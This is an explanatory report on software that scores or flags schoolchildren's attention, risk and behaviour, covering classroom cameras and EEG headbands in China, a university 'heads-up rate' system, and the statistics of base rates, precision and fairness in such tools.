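# Algorithmic Scoring of Children's Behaviour and Character in Schools

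## How software turns a child's behaviour into a score

Schools in several countries use software that scores, ranks or flags pupils based on behaviour such as how attentive they look, what they type, how often they miss class, and how closely their records resemble those of children who later dropped out. At Chifeng No. 4 Middle School in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, software calculated that one boy spent 94.08 percent of class time focusing over one week, compared with an average of 84.64 percent for his grade. It also recorded him writing for 4.65 percent of class time, which was below average, and answering one question in English class. Zhang Haopeng, who ran Hanwang Education, the company behind the software, read these figures off a phone to a reporter for Sixth Tone's *Camera Above the Classroom* in early 2019. Zhang concluded that the boy didn't like answering questions in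 English, "so maybe his parents and teacher should do something."

So a pupil who scored almost ten points above his grade for focus still came out as a case for adults to act on.

### Trace, proxy, score, response

In Chifeng, a camera above the blackboard photographed the whole class once a second. Software found each face and sorted what the pupil was doing into one of five categories: listening, answering questions, writing, interacting with other pupils, or sleeping. These behaviours served as a proxy for attention, which cannot be measured directly. From a week of this data, the software calculated a score, a number or rank attached to a pupil or a class. Parents and teachers then saw the result in an app.

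Some systems produce a flag (or alert) instead of a score. A flag is a notice to staff that a pupil's behaviour or writing has met a software rule or threshold. The steps are otherwise the same, even in systems that look very different.

| System | Trace | Proxy | Score or flag | Adult's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom cameras | Video of the class | Posture, head position, facial expression | Attention score | A word from a teacher or parent |
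| Student monitoring software, which scans pupils' school accounts, devices and browsing | Messages, searches, documents | Worrying words or topics | Alert | A check by staff, sometimes a call to parents or police |
| Early warning system, a statistical model that predicts who will drop out or fail | Attendance, marks and other school records | Resemblance to past pupils who left | Risk score | Extra support, in principle |
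| A police list in Florida | Grades and attendance | Resemblance to a profile of future offenders | A place on the list | Police attention |

Engagement detection software uses video or sensors to estimate how attentive a pupil is. Emotion recognition software infers feelings or intentions from the face, voice or other bodily signals.

The harm an error causes often depends on how people respond to the alert, though debate about these tools tends to focus on the software. *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) describes a 2025 case in Baltimore in which a weapon-detection system flagged a teenager's bag of chips. A school resource officer reviewed the alert and correctly saw no threat, but the principal had phoned the police by then. They aimed their guns at the boy, Taki Allen, who was 16, and ordered him to his knees before putting him in handcuffs.

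### Two ways for a score to be wrong

In 2018 a photo leaked from a Beijing school that was testing the same Hanwang system. It showed a pupil with his head in his desk drawer and a red rectangle labelled "Distracted" around his face. He Shanyun, who teaches education at Zhejiang University, told Sixth Tone that a pupil doing this might be looking for a pen, and that two pupils who are talking might be discussing the teacher's question.

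In He's example, the camera correctly detected a head in the desk. It helps to ask separately whether the software detects the proxy correctly and whether the proxy stands for the quality that the score is named after. Sharper lenses, more photos per second and better models all help with detection, but they don't show whether a lowered head means a wandering mind, or whether a pupil who stares at the blackboard is thinking about the lesson.

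*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought social scientists' vocabulary for the second problem to computing. A construct is a quality that people cannot observe directly, such as attention, character or risk, and must infer from things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is named after. Judging it requires several kinds of evidence: whether the measure covers all of the quality, whether it accidentally picks up other things, whether it agrees with sound measures of the same quality, and what consequences its use has.

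Their examples come from outside the classroom but apply easily to it. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but police arrest some innocent people and never arrest some guilty ones. Models that pick patients for extra medical care have used past spending as a proxy for need, which understates the need of people who had trouble getting care. In one such model, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black, a smaller share than the state of Black patients' health in the United States would lead one to expect.

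A measure should also be reliable, meaning it gives similar results for the same person when the quality it measures has not changed. A model that rated teachers by their pupils' test scores gave a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. That jump was too large to reflect a change in teaching over one summer.

Jacobs and Wallach also warn that two measures based on the same proxy will agree whether or not the proxy is any good. This matters for vendors' accuracy claims. If a vendor asks people to watch classroom video and mark who looks attentive, and its software matches those marks 95 percent of the time, the vendor has good evidence that the software can detect who looks attentive. It has almost no evidence that the software can detect who is paying attention, because the people were also judging by appearance.

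### Why most flags for a rare problem are wrong

Suppose now that the proxy is sound and the software works well. It can still be wrong about most of the pupils it flags.

Take 10,000 pupils, of whom 100 are truly at risk of something serious. That makes the base rate, which is how common the thing is among all the pupils screened, 1 percent. Say the system flags 80 percent of the pupils at risk. Say too that its false positive rate, the share of pupils without the risk whom it flags anyway, is 5 percent. Then:

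- of the 100 pupils at risk, the system flags 80 and misses 20;
- of the other 9,900, it flags 495 by mistake;
- staff receive 575 flags, of which 80 are right.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 80 divided by 575, or about 14 percent, so about six in seven flags are for children who are not at risk.

If the problem is ten times rarer, with a base rate of 0.1 percent, only 10 of 10,000 pupils are at risk. The same software flags 8 of them, along with 5 percent of the other 9,990, or about 500 children. Precision falls to 1.6 percent, meaning that roughly one in 63 flagged pupils is at risk.

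The general rule, with b for the base rate, s for the share of at-risk pupils flagged and f for the false positive rate, is:

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

When the base rate b is small, false flags come from a very large group of pupils and correct flags from a very small one. For even half its flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 percent, the system would have to cut its false positive rate from 5 percent to about 0.8 percent without missing any more of the pupils at risk. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, it would have to cut its false positive rate to about 0.08 percent.

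A vendor could truthfully call the system in the first example 95 percent accurate, since it classifies 9,485 of the 10,000 pupils correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would be 99 percent accurate.

Precision therefore depends heavily on what the software is looking for. In a 2025 survey by SAMHSA (2026), the US government's agency for mental health and substance use, 10.3 percent of Americans aged 12 to 17 reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year and 2.9 percent reported an attempt. At those rates, precision rises to about 65 percent for serious thoughts and 32 percent for attempts. This supports screening for common troubles. But these are yearly rates, while monitoring software scans daily, and the share of pupils in crisis on any given day is smaller.

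Real algorithms do somewhat worse than the example. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records, most of them from patients rather than schools. The algorithms identified between 45 and 82 percent of the people who went on to die by suicide or need hospital treatment for self-harm, and wrongly flagged 5 to 9 percent of everyone else. Between 6 and 17 percent of their flags were correct. In the general population, where about 0.01 percent of people die by suicide each year, only about one in a thousand suicide flags from an algorithm of this quality would be correct. The review concluded that such tools are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to treat first.

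The same review shows how a study can make a tool look much better than it is. Edgcomb's 2023 study tested an algorithm on the records of 600 children from emergency departments and reached a precision of 90 percent. The researchers had put the sample together so that nearly half of the children had harmed themselves. With the same error rates, the algorithm's precision would drop to about 9.5 percent in a population where 1 percent of children are at risk.

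Software that scans messages a pupil has just typed may have better evidence than hospital records provide, but the same arithmetic applies to it.

### Errors that fall unevenly

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of children. One cause of these differences is that developers often train models on whatever records are easiest to get, and the models do worst on the groups that appear least in those records. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) cites a 2022 review by Baker and Hawn, who found that educational algorithms performed unequally by race, gender, nationality and disability, among other things. They also noted that many biases remain unknown because nobody has looked for them.

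Another cause is mathematical, and better data will not remove it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 pupils in group A will drop out, and 50 of the 1,000 in group B. In both groups, a system flags 80 percent of future dropouts and 5 percent of the other pupils. In group A it makes 160 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, a precision of 80 percent. In group B it makes 40 correct flags and about 48 wrong ones, a precision of 46 percent. A flagged pupil in group A is therefore much more likely to drop out than one in group B.

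A school could require that a flag be equally likely to be correct in both groups. To raise precision in group B to 80 percent, the system would have to flag only about 1 percent of B's non-dropouts. But then a child in group A who was never going to drop out would be about five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a similar child in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues, and Chouldechova in a parallel result, proved more generally that when base rates differ between groups, no imperfect system can satisfy all the usual definitions of fairness at once, so someone has to choose which unfairness to accept.

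Schools rarely get to make that choice, because they buy the software and cannot change the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) simulated this position with 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They tried six ways of adjusting an early warning system's results after the model had produced them. The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing them. Two of them helped groups that were already better off, because they used group size to decide which groups were disadvantaged. The system also gave international students the highest predicted chances of success, so it could easily miss one who was struggling. Critics of these systems mostly discuss children whom the software wrongly flags, but the children it misses deserve as much attention.

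### Labels that make their own evidence

Suppose two boys each break a rule ten times in a term. Teachers notice two of the first boy's offences. The software has flagged the second boy, so they watch him more closely and notice six of his. He now has three times as many recorded offences, and anyone who checks the flag against the records will wrongly conclude that the software was right.

That mechanism changes only what adults write down, but a label may also change the child. Research that Jones, of the University of Pittsburgh, co-wrote on North Carolina schools found that higher teacher expectations themselves raised test scores in grades four to eight. The finding is persuasive because the method isolated differences in expectation that did not come from the pupils' own ability. But the research concerned teachers' beliefs, not software, and it does not show that a low score on a dashboard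 does comparable harm.

Labelling theory, a harsher version from criminology, holds that an official response to a young person's misconduct tends to make later offending more likely. The idea goes back to Frank Tannenbaum, who wrote that "the person becomes the thing he is described as being" (quoted in *Does contact with the justice system deter or promote future delinquency?*). Ray and Boitey apply the same reasoning to the Florida list. They argue that when police treat a child as a future criminal, the child comes to distrust them and pulls away from school, and the prediction starts to come true.

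A flag can also improve the outcome it predicts. If a school flags a girl as a likely dropout, helps her, and she graduates, she will appear in the data as a false positive. Useful help prompted by flags therefore makes a system look less accurate, while neglect or suspicion prompted by them makes it look more accurate. Comparing predictions with outcomes cannot show whether a flag does any good. That requires comparing similar pupils with and without the flag.

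### Why schools want these tools, and the argument over them

The demand comes mostly from adults who are short of time and afraid of missing something. Zhang promoted the Chifeng cameras by saying that a class may have 50 pupils and a teacher "only has one pair of eyes". The United States had 371 pupils for every school counsellor in 2024–25, according to the American School Counselor Association (ASCA, 2026), which recommends 250. High schools now meet that standard, but elementary and middle schools have between 571 and 694 pupils per counsellor.

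Suicide is a major concern for schools, even though SAMHSA's figures for adolescents have fallen since 2021. In 2025, 738,000 Americans aged 12 to 17 reported an attempt. School shootings are also a major concern, and after one, administrators come under great pressure to act and companies offer them products. Concern about dropout is older. *DMP_AI* (Yang et al., 2024) cites a 2016 report on a US Department of Education survey in which slightly more than half of public high schools already had an early warning system.

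The case for flagging is strongest when the worked example is broken down by counsellor. At 371 pupils each, 10,000 pupils have 27 counsellors, and each counsellor has three or four pupils at serious risk. Even at 14 percent precision, software narrows each counsellor's search from 371 pupils to about 21, three of whom are at serious risk. The alternative to software is human judgment, which has its own biases. Education Next's *Racial bias hinders college degree attainment* reports Gershenson and Papageorge's finding that white teachers were nine percentage points less likely than Black colleagues to expect the same Black student to earn a college degree.

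On the other side, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that schools, courts and employers should treat any system that makes decisions about people by predicting their future as illegitimate by default, until its developer shows otherwise. Their objections include the poor proxies, unequal errors and interventions that alter the outcome discussed earlier. They add that models do badly on populations unlike the ones they were trained on, that people's lives are hard to predict with any method, and that people adapt to whatever is measured, as a pupil could by learning to face the blackboard. Their strongest objection is that developers sell these systems as a way to save staff time, but a fair process for contesting each score would use up that time. The argument applies directly to dropout scores and lists of predicted offenders, but less well to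 attention scores, which claim to describe the present.

Which side is right depends on how the school responds to a flag. If a counsellor asks a friendly question, six wrong flags in seven waste some time and cause some awkwardness. If the school responds with a search, a suspension or a police visit, the same precision is indefensible. Surveillance does some harm even when the response is friendly. Ray and Boitey write that pupils tell researchers it makes them less willing to trust adults or to open up about their own troubles or a friend's.

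### What is different about children

Pupils' consent to being scored means little, even where somebody asks for it, because they have to attend school and the school that scores them also marks and disciplines them. The Beijing school in the leaked photo had not told its pupils about the system. Hu Lin, a law professor in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that parents will not risk a child's future by standing up to an institution with the power to "evaluate, punish, and expel". In the United States, the main federal law on school records lets officials with a "legitimate educational interest" see those records without a parent's consent.

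Children also change so quickly that Hanwang's technicians had to photograph pupils again every couple of months because their faces no longer matched the files. A judgment of a child's conduct or character probably goes out of date just as fast, but nobody has the same practical reason to update it.

*As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) describes education apps that expose pupils' data and let companies build profiles that can follow a child for decades. Neither of the two main US federal laws on children's data comprehensively requires organisations that hold it to collect and keep only what they need.

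## Classroom cameras and headbands in China

The best-documented trial of attention scoring in a Chinese school took place in 2018 at Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, which, despite its name, teaches pupils of high-school age. The school developed the system with Hikvision, a Hangzhou company and the world's biggest maker of surveillance cameras, and unveiled it that May at a seminar on "smart campuses". ARTICLE 19 (2021), a free-expression group based in London, reconstructed the trial from Chinese press reports. Sixth Tone's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom*, a two-part edition of *Camera Above the Classroom*, adds interviews with pupils and the vice principal.

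### Hangzhou No. 11: a grade for sitting up

Hikvision's cameras stood at the front of the classroom and scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds. At each scan, software classified each pupil's behaviour as reading, writing, listening, standing up, raising a hand or lying on the desk. It also labelled each face with one of seven expressions: neutral, happy, sad, angry, scared, surprised, and a seventh that Sixth Tone reports as disappointed and ARTICLE 19 reports as disgusted.

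The software turned these labels into a score and gave each pupil an A, B or C. Administrators said the only behaviour that counted against a pupil was resting the head on the desk. A pupil who did this often enough to pass a preset threshold got a C. Twenty minutes into each lesson, when the software had scanned each pupil about 40 times, a screen near the teacher's desk listed those it rated inattentive for three minutes.

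Another screen, in the hallway, showed each class's overall attention level, so anybody walking past could compare and rank the classes. Hallway monitors also counted how many pupils were making "sour faces".

If putting their head on the desk was the only behaviour that could lower a pupil's grade, the purpose of recording facial expressions is unclear. Press coverage cited by ARTICLE 19 suggests one purpose was to judge teachers, since the school could compare how many pupils in the same class were labelled "happy" under two different teachers.

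Accounts of the trial conflict. The school said it had tested the system on only two tenth-grade classes, while Sixth Tone describes cameras and score screens in every classroom. Vice principal Zhang Guanchao said the system analysed groups and not individuals, but ARTICLE 19 points out that the alerts to teachers named individual pupils. Zhang also said the data would not affect judgments of pupils' academic performance, then told the Beijing News that he could not yet discuss whether the system would extend to evaluations.

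The people who ran the trial described it as help for teachers. A teacher surnamed Li, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *High School Students in Eastern China to Get Facial Monitoring in Class*, said it would show where pupils lost concentration, so that the teacher could go over those parts again. It is reasonable for a teacher to want to know this, and a figure for the whole class would show it without identifying anyone. Principal Ni Ziyuan said the school stored no video, only the behaviour data that the software extracted from it. Some parents elsewhere liked the idea enough to raise money online for similar cameras in their own children's classrooms (Vanderklippe, 2019, *In China, classroom cameras scan student faces for emotion*).

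One pupil told Sixth Tone she felt shocked and scared when the teacher demonstrated the system, because the camera could magnify its view 25 times and read the characters in her notebook. Another said nobody in his class dared to nap or even yawn, and everyone spent the lesson trying to stay awake. During breaks, he said, "We all collapse on the desks, sleeping."

Pupils quoted by ARTICLE 19 also said that attentive classmates sometimes got a C. One called the system "very inaccurate" and another said the class rarely looked at it. A teacher admitted to glancing at the screen now and then but had never criticised a pupil for appearing on it, so the alerts in that teacher's lessons did little direct harm and had no obvious benefit.

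Zhang Guanchao accepted that the software could mark a sick pupil with his head on the desk as inattentive. He proposed that the school nurse's office keep a "white list" of ill pupils. This would correct that error but add health information to an attention system, and pupils who had slept badly or were upset could still be marked as inattentive.

### Did the school switch it off?

ARTICLE 19 found some reports that the school had scaled back the system and others that the school had removed it. The Financial Times reported in July 2018 that the school had stopped using it in May, the same month as the unveiling. But Zhang Guanchao described the system as still running when a Sixth Tone reporter phoned him in early 2019. He said the school had updated it so that it no longer evaluated expressions and gave a negative score only to pupils lying on their desks.

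The cameras were most likely paused in mid-2018 and then restarted in a narrower form. Only one newspaper reported the pause, though, and the cameras may have run throughout. Zhang Guanchao's statement makes it unlikely that they were completely removed before 2019, and neither account shows what happened later.

The change was also smaller than it sounds, because it removed only the expression labels and left the penalty the same. Administrators had said at the launch that only a head on the desk counted against a pupil. The labels were still the right part to drop, since a camera can at least detect whether a head is on a desk.

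### Niulanshan: reports the pupils didn't know about

Niulanshan First Secondary School in Beijing used the Class Care System made by Hanwang, the company behind the cameras at Chifeng. Hanwang launched the system in December 2017 and was testing it in seven schools by early 2019. One 16-year-old pupil at Niulanshan, who asked Sixth Tone to call him Jason Todd, learned of the system in September 2018 from the leaked photo, when he recognised his school's badge on the pupils' shirts.

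The school had told none of its roughly 3,300 pupils about the system. Guo Yuzhuo, Jason's teacher, said the school would inform parents "when it's time to do so" and wanted to avoid obstruction from reluctant pupils and parents. Zhang Haopeng, who ran Hanwang Education, had assured the reporter that no school could use the system without pupils' consent. But Dong Wencheng, a Hanwang technician, said the company only suggested that schools ask for it: "If they don't, there's nothing we can do." On the day the reporter visited, teachers sent pupils, without saying why, to a music room to have their faces photographed from several angles.

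The system produced a weekly report for each pupil, which teachers and, at least at Chifeng, parents could open in an app. An arrow beside the score showed whether it had gone up or down, and a bar chart showed how many minutes the pupil had spent concentrating, sleeping or talking. Parents could also see recent photos of the class with every face blurred except their own child's.

The report on the Chifeng boy put his focus at 94.08 percent of class time, against a grade average of 84.64 percent. It put his writing time at 4.65 percent, which according to Sixth Tone was "10.57 percent lower than the grade average". If that gap is in percentage points, the average pupil spent 15.22 percent of the time writing. The averages for focusing and writing would then add up to 99.86 percent, leaving almost no time for any other activity.

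The simplest explanation is that the software counted each moment as either focusing or writing, so pupils lost focus time when they took notes. If so, the boy scored higher on focus than his grade mainly because he wrote less than everybody else. Sixth Tone gives no formula, and the sum could be a coincidence. But a parent could not have told from the app whether 94 percent meant that the boy listened closely or that he took no notes.

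Hanwang's staff were proudest of the sampling rate. Dong told the reporter that Hikvision scanned a class only 80 times in a 40-minute lesson, while Hanwang did so 2,400 times. The extra scans improve accuracy less than these figures suggest. If a pupil spends a tenth of each lesson with his head down, 80 scans at more or less random moments would typically misstate that share by about three percentage points in one lesson, by chance alone, and by less than one point over a week of 25 lessons. Scanning every second removes most of the remaining error, but it does not make it any clearer what a lowered head means.

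The people who had the reports made little use of them. Guo was impressed but opened them only occasionally, to look for abnormal figures, and said that teachers wanted to know what the numbers meant. Principal Wang Peidong said, "It's not very useful," and asked whether a teacher standing at the front needs AI to tell her that a pupil is sleeping. The reporter looked into Guo's classroom from the door and saw three pupils napping behind stacks of books.

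Wang kept the cameras because Zhang Haopeng was a former pupil who wanted to run experiments there, and because they cost the school nothing. Sixth Tone calculated from Hanwang's prices that equipping a school of 36 classrooms would cost at least 1.38 million yuan (roughly 200,000 US dollars at the time). None of the seven schools had paid this, because government incentives for AI covered the installation. A school that gets a system for free doesn't have to decide whether the reports are worth the money, which helps explain why one that the principal thought useless stayed in place.

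Zhang Haopeng defended the system by saying that teachers notice the smartest and the naughtiest pupils, and that he wanted to help the "often-ignored, average students" in between. That is a real problem in a class of 50, but Sixth Tone records no case of the weekly reports leading a teacher to help such a pupil. Asked what pupils thought of the system, he said, "They hate it." Pupils at Chifeng had unplugged the cameras the day before their final exams.

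### Acting attentive

Some Hangzhou pupils worked out that they only had to stare straight ahead for the system to rate them as attentive, according to ARTICLE 19. Chinese academics had warned that pupils would develop "performative personalities", feigning interest in class because the school had made interest another measure of performance.

Experts disagreed about what schools should do. Xiong Bingqi, of Shanghai Jiaotong University, wanted them to take the cameras down. He Shanyun, the education scholar at Zhejiang University who objected to the "Distracted" label in the leaked photo, thought pupils would act less if schools used the data only to follow their progress, not to reward or punish them. Hu Lin, the Shanghai law professor, compared the cameras to the panopticon, a circular prison whose inmates never know whether the guard is watching and so must always behave as if he is.

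He Shanyun's proposal is the most practical, but pupils would have to believe it. Niulanshan is not reported to have attached marks or penalties to its scores, yet Jason Todd was still afraid that his score would one day decide whether he got into his chosen university. His fear was reasonable because school records matter so much in China, and a promise from a school that had not told its pupils what the cameras were for would have done little to calm it.

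Zhang Haopeng wasn't worried that pupils would only pretend to pay attention. He told Sixth Tone that everybody plays a role sometimes, and that a pupil who pretended to listen for eight hours a day might develop a real habit. This could be true for some pupils, and one at Hangzhou No. 11 said they no longer dared to be absent-minded in class. But the boy whose classmates slept through every break said that the effort of staying awake left none for the lesson. Nobody involved appears to have tested which effect was larger.

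All of this evidence comes from a small number of pupils. Sixth Tone's reporter interviewed about a dozen. ARTICLE 19 found that none of the few pupils interviewed in the press supported their school's system. Pupils who agree to talk to a journalist about cameras may well be those who dislike them most.

Even vendors had noticed that looking attentive is different from learning. Taigusys Computing, a Chinese company whose software combines expressions and behaviour with marks, sorted pupils into types. The "falsely earnest type" listens attentively but gets bad grades, while one type of "top student" listens without focus but is strong at self-study and gets good grades. An attention score would flag this top student to the teacher for correction. The label "falsely earnest" implies that the other pupil is faking attention, when he might simply find the subject hard.

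The Chinese deployments show that pupils change their behaviour once they know it is being measured. Tests of how accurately software reads faces and postures are a separate body of evidence and can miss this effect.

### The headbands at Jinhua

In 2019, pupils at a primary school in Xiaoshun, a township of Jinhua in the same province as Hangzhou, wore headbands that measured brain signals. The headbands were made by BrainCo, a start-up based in Somerville, Massachusetts. Part of their appeal was that a brain signal ought to be harder to fake than a posture. *China's Efforts to Lead the Way in AI Start in Its Classrooms* (Wang, Hong and Tai, 2019), a Wall Street Journal report, describes their use during a lesson.

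Pupils put on the headbands, meditated for two minutes and then competed in a simulated rocket race on the classroom screen. Each child's rocket flew higher as their attention score rose and slowed as it fell. Pupils kept the headbands on for the ordinary lesson that followed. Three electrodes, one on the forehead and two behind the ears, picked up electrical activity and sent the data to the teacher's computer, where software issued alerts during the lesson and an analysis at the end. The headband's forehead light was green in photos of the class that NetEase's *给学生戴“智能头环”防走神* ("Pupils wear 'smart headbands' to stop their minds wandering") describes.

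Parents also received the headband readings, which they had no way to check. Yang Zhenxuan, a sixth-grader, said that when his parents saw low concentration they would "roll their eyes or ask me to face the wall" and think about his mistakes.

The headbands use electroencephalography (EEG), which records tiny changes in voltage on the scalp. Software usually splits the signal into slow and fast rhythms. Fast rhythms tend to become stronger relative to slow ones when a person is alert, and a common index of engagement divides the strength of the fast rhythms by that of the slow ones. Neither report gives BrainCo's own formula, but any score of this kind faces two difficulties.

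One problem with the headbands is noise. The brain signals they measure are a few tens of millionths of a volt, and a blink can produce a signal several times larger. Muscles in the forehead and jaw also produce electrical activity, some of it at the same frequencies as fast brain rhythms. Frowning, clenching the teeth or reading aloud can therefore look like concentration unless the software filters out the muscle activity, which is difficult with so few electrodes on a moving child. Laboratory researchers use many more electrodes and ask people to sit still.

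The other difficulty, which would remain even with a perfect signal, is that alertness isn't the same as attention to the lesson. A girl planning her birthday party may be as alert as one doing fractions, and a pupil watching her rocket climb is attending to the rocket rather than the lesson. To show that the score measures attention in class, BrainCo would have to compare it with an independent measure, such as how much of the lesson each child could recall afterwards, and show that it predicts this better than a teacher's guess.

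Max Newlon, president of BrainCo's US office, said the company wanted to take teachers' intuition about who is engaged and "make it a measurable metric". That is a rather low standard, since a score that only reproduced a teacher's intuition would give her no new information. The Journal's report has one sentence on the scientific doubts, which says that sceptics question whether current research can interpret the signals accurately, and it names no neuroscientist on either side.

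The school's evidence came from Zhang Yiwei, a language teacher. She said pupils answered more loudly from the first lesson with the headbands, and that after half a semester her class had moved up two places in the test rankings of the school's fourth-grade classes. Yang said his marks had improved too. The headbands could have caused these changes, but one class moving up two places could also be luck, or the result of a teacher trying harder with a new device.

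Zhang Yiwei said the headband worked "like a psychological hint", because pupils felt watched and so read louder and paid attention. If she was right, an empty headband would have worked equally well. An inexpensive trial could have tested this by giving half the classes dummy headbands.

The Journal's report appeared on 24 October 2019, and a public outcry followed at the end of the month. Education officials then ordered the school to stop using the headbands, as Sixth Tone's *School Ordered To Ax Brainwave-Detecting Headgear for Students* reported. BrainCo had by then shipped more than 20,000 headbands to China, but the order applied to one school, so it doesn't show what happened to the rest. The Journal's report dates the start of the school's trial to December 2018, while Sixth Tone dates it to September 2019.

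In the same report, Min Haibo, whose company sold robots that took attendance and analysed children's behaviour in nearly 4,000 Chinese kindergartens, said that about 30 percent of those schools had not told parents about the analysis.

### Nanjing University: counting raised heads

The argument returned in November 2026, this time over adult students. Nanjing University had bought a "smart classroom" system for its Xianlin campus. The winning bid was more than 31.52 million yuan, according to China Newsweek's *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* ("Students only look up when we talk about friends or dating", 2026). The system covers 113 classrooms and lecture halls, according to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), an article on the site's archive of Chinese online writing. If the contract covers only those rooms, the price was about 279,000 yuan per room.

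The specification called for face detection, automatic headcounts, roll call without any action by students, and a *taitoulü*, or "heads-up rate", the share of students with their heads raised. The system could reportedly also track whether the lecturer was standing, sitting or walking around, and flag "sensitive words" in class discussion. Flagging words may be the most worrying function in a university, where discussion is a large part of the work, although the heads-up rate got most of the attention.

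A screenshot of one lecture set off the dispute. It showed 159 students expected, 95 present, 70 late, an attendance rate of 59.75 percent and a heads-up rate of 92.63 percent.

The heads-up rate, meant to show engagement, was above 92 percent. That matches 88 of the 95 students in the room, but only 55 percent of the 159 who should have been there. Sixty-four students were absent, and if the 70 latecomers were among those present, only 25 arrived on time. Because the rate leaves out absent students, it would be even higher if only the keenest attended.

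Posts that spread with the screenshot said that attendance would count towards students' coursework marks and that serious offenders could be barred from the exam. Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026), a news report on the "heads-up rate" dispute, summarises the university's response of 4 November. The university said that the system no longer counted raised heads, that the claimed link to marks was untrue, and that the system did not collect faces or other biometric data or carry out face recognition without authorisation. China Newsweek adds that the university planned only to pilot an attendance count that term, to support changes in teaching.

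These denials are only partial. The phrase "no longer" implies that the system had been counting raised heads. In Caixin's version, the promise about faces rules out only what is done "without authorisation", and does not specify whose. Software can count heads by detecting faces without identifying anyone, but an automatic roll call has to identify each student, and the university had specified one. No published evidence shows that the university ever switched that function on, but a later administration could use any of the equipment's capabilities.

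Ye Kefei, a blogger translated by China Digital Times, objected to the heads-up rate for much the same reason that He Shanyun had objected to the "Distracted" label. Ye also predicted that students competing for scholarships and graduate places would start to perform for the cameras.

### How other universities use the count

Nanjing was not unusual. China Newsweek reports that Jiangnan University, Shenyang Institute of Technology and Ningxia Institute of Science and Technology use classroom data from AI systems in routine inspections of teaching. He (2026), in *壹快评｜大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控*, a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai, also lists Jiangnan, along with Heilongjiang, Wenzhou and Northeast Forestry universities. Peking University's *University of Science and Technology of China's Smart Education Analysis System* describes how that university quantifies classroom behaviour from video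 to evaluate teaching, which brings the number named besides Nanjing to seven. The true total is certainly higher, but none of these sources gives a national count.

Most of these systems report "three rates": attendance, the share of students with their heads up, and the share of front-row seats filled. Some add a fourth for interaction. The rates are usually used mainly to evaluate the teacher. Before they had software for this, Chinese universities sent inspectors into lectures to count raised heads. At Wuhan University's School of Urban Design, attendance and raised heads make up 30 percent of the rating of classroom teaching, not counting major teaching awards. A lecturer who ranks in the university's bottom ten twice in a row loses the right to lead a course the next term. A lecturer in Henan told China Newsweek that his college posts low heads-up figures in a staff group chat, which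 has no formal effect but embarrasses people.

The software makes that kind of pressure continuous, although not every university applies it. A leading university in Shaanxi has had cameras in every multimedia classroom for years, but an associate professor there said it did not use the data to decide staff pay, promotion or students' marks.

A philosophy lecturer whom China Newsweek calls Liu Han estimated that about 10 percent of his students looked up during lectures. This didn't worry him, because the most popular teacher from his student days had done no better. His university's system could flag a student who seemed to be playing a game on a phone held sideways, but it couldn't tell whether a student with a laptop was taking notes, and a teacher still had to go and check. Liu didn't have time to do that with 50 to 100 students in a room.

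Teachers also had a reason not to check. The university asks them to raise the heads-up rate, but students grade their teaching at the end of term, and several lecturers said that strict discipline would lower the marks they receive.

### The claim of 14 percent better attention

According to He's commentary in Yicai, an unnamed university said that attendance rose by 16 percent and students' attention by 14 percent after it introduced one of these systems.

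The attendance claim is plausible, and a university could check it by hand. That would be worth doing because when an inspector visited Liu Han's class, the electronic sign-in showed three students absent, while a roll call found ten absent.

The attention claim is different, because the system meant to improve attention very probably also measured it. Suppose that 70 of 100 students look up during a lecture, and 60 of them are listening. The university then announces that cameras are counting raised heads, and ten more students look up without listening. The heads-up rate rises from 70 to 80 percent, a 14 percent increase, while the number of students listening stays at 60.

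The 14 percent figure could also reflect a real improvement, since some students who look up because of a camera will end up hearing something. The claim does not distinguish between the two possibilities. It also leaves out how the university measured the rate before the system arrived. The university must either have run the cameras for a while without telling students or have used another method, such as human inspectors, in which case the 14 percent compares two different measures.

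The same problem affects Zhang Guanchao's claim that the Hangzhou cameras improved pupils' classroom habits within a month. A penalty for putting heads on desks would make pupils do it less, whether or not they learned more.

A fair test of the cameras needs an outcome measured without them. A university could introduce them in some courses a term before others and compare marks on the same exam, or give short unannounced quizzes on the lecture. No such study appears in the accounts of these deployments, although schools and universities have used the systems since 2017 and already set exams.

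The case for using the cameras to track a whole class is more modest and holds up better. Artem Kukharenko, whose Russian company Ntechlab developed its own emotion-recognition software, told Vanderklippe that even the best technology doesn't work well on individuals, and that in a classroom it would be better to watch how the whole class changed over time. He's commentary makes a similar recommendation. Averaging over a class cancels out many random mistakes, such as those caused by a pupil blinking, but not mistakes that everyone shares. If the whole class has learned to stare straight ahead, the average will be precise but wrong. Still, a lecturer who learns that most heads dropped at minute 25 can ask why without getting any student into trouble.

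### Chinese schools in 2025 and 2026

There is much less recent evidence about primary and secondary schools than about universities. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), a June report by the state news agency, describes many uses of AI in schools but mentions no attention-scoring cameras. At a primary school in Shenyang, computer vision times sprints and analyses pupils' movements on the athletics track, and heart-rate monitors issue safety alerts in physical education. At Beijing No. 13 High School, software uses pupils' past errors and classroom performance data to set different homework for each pupil. A teacher there said the software provides "an individual diagnostic profile for each student".

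Xinhua's silence about attention cameras is weak evidence that schools have stopped using them. A state agency writing about schools that embrace AI has little reason to bring up a practice that caused national outcries in 2018 and 2019. In September 2019 the education ministry also called for tighter rules on data collection in schools, which would have made administrators less keen to publicise the cameras.

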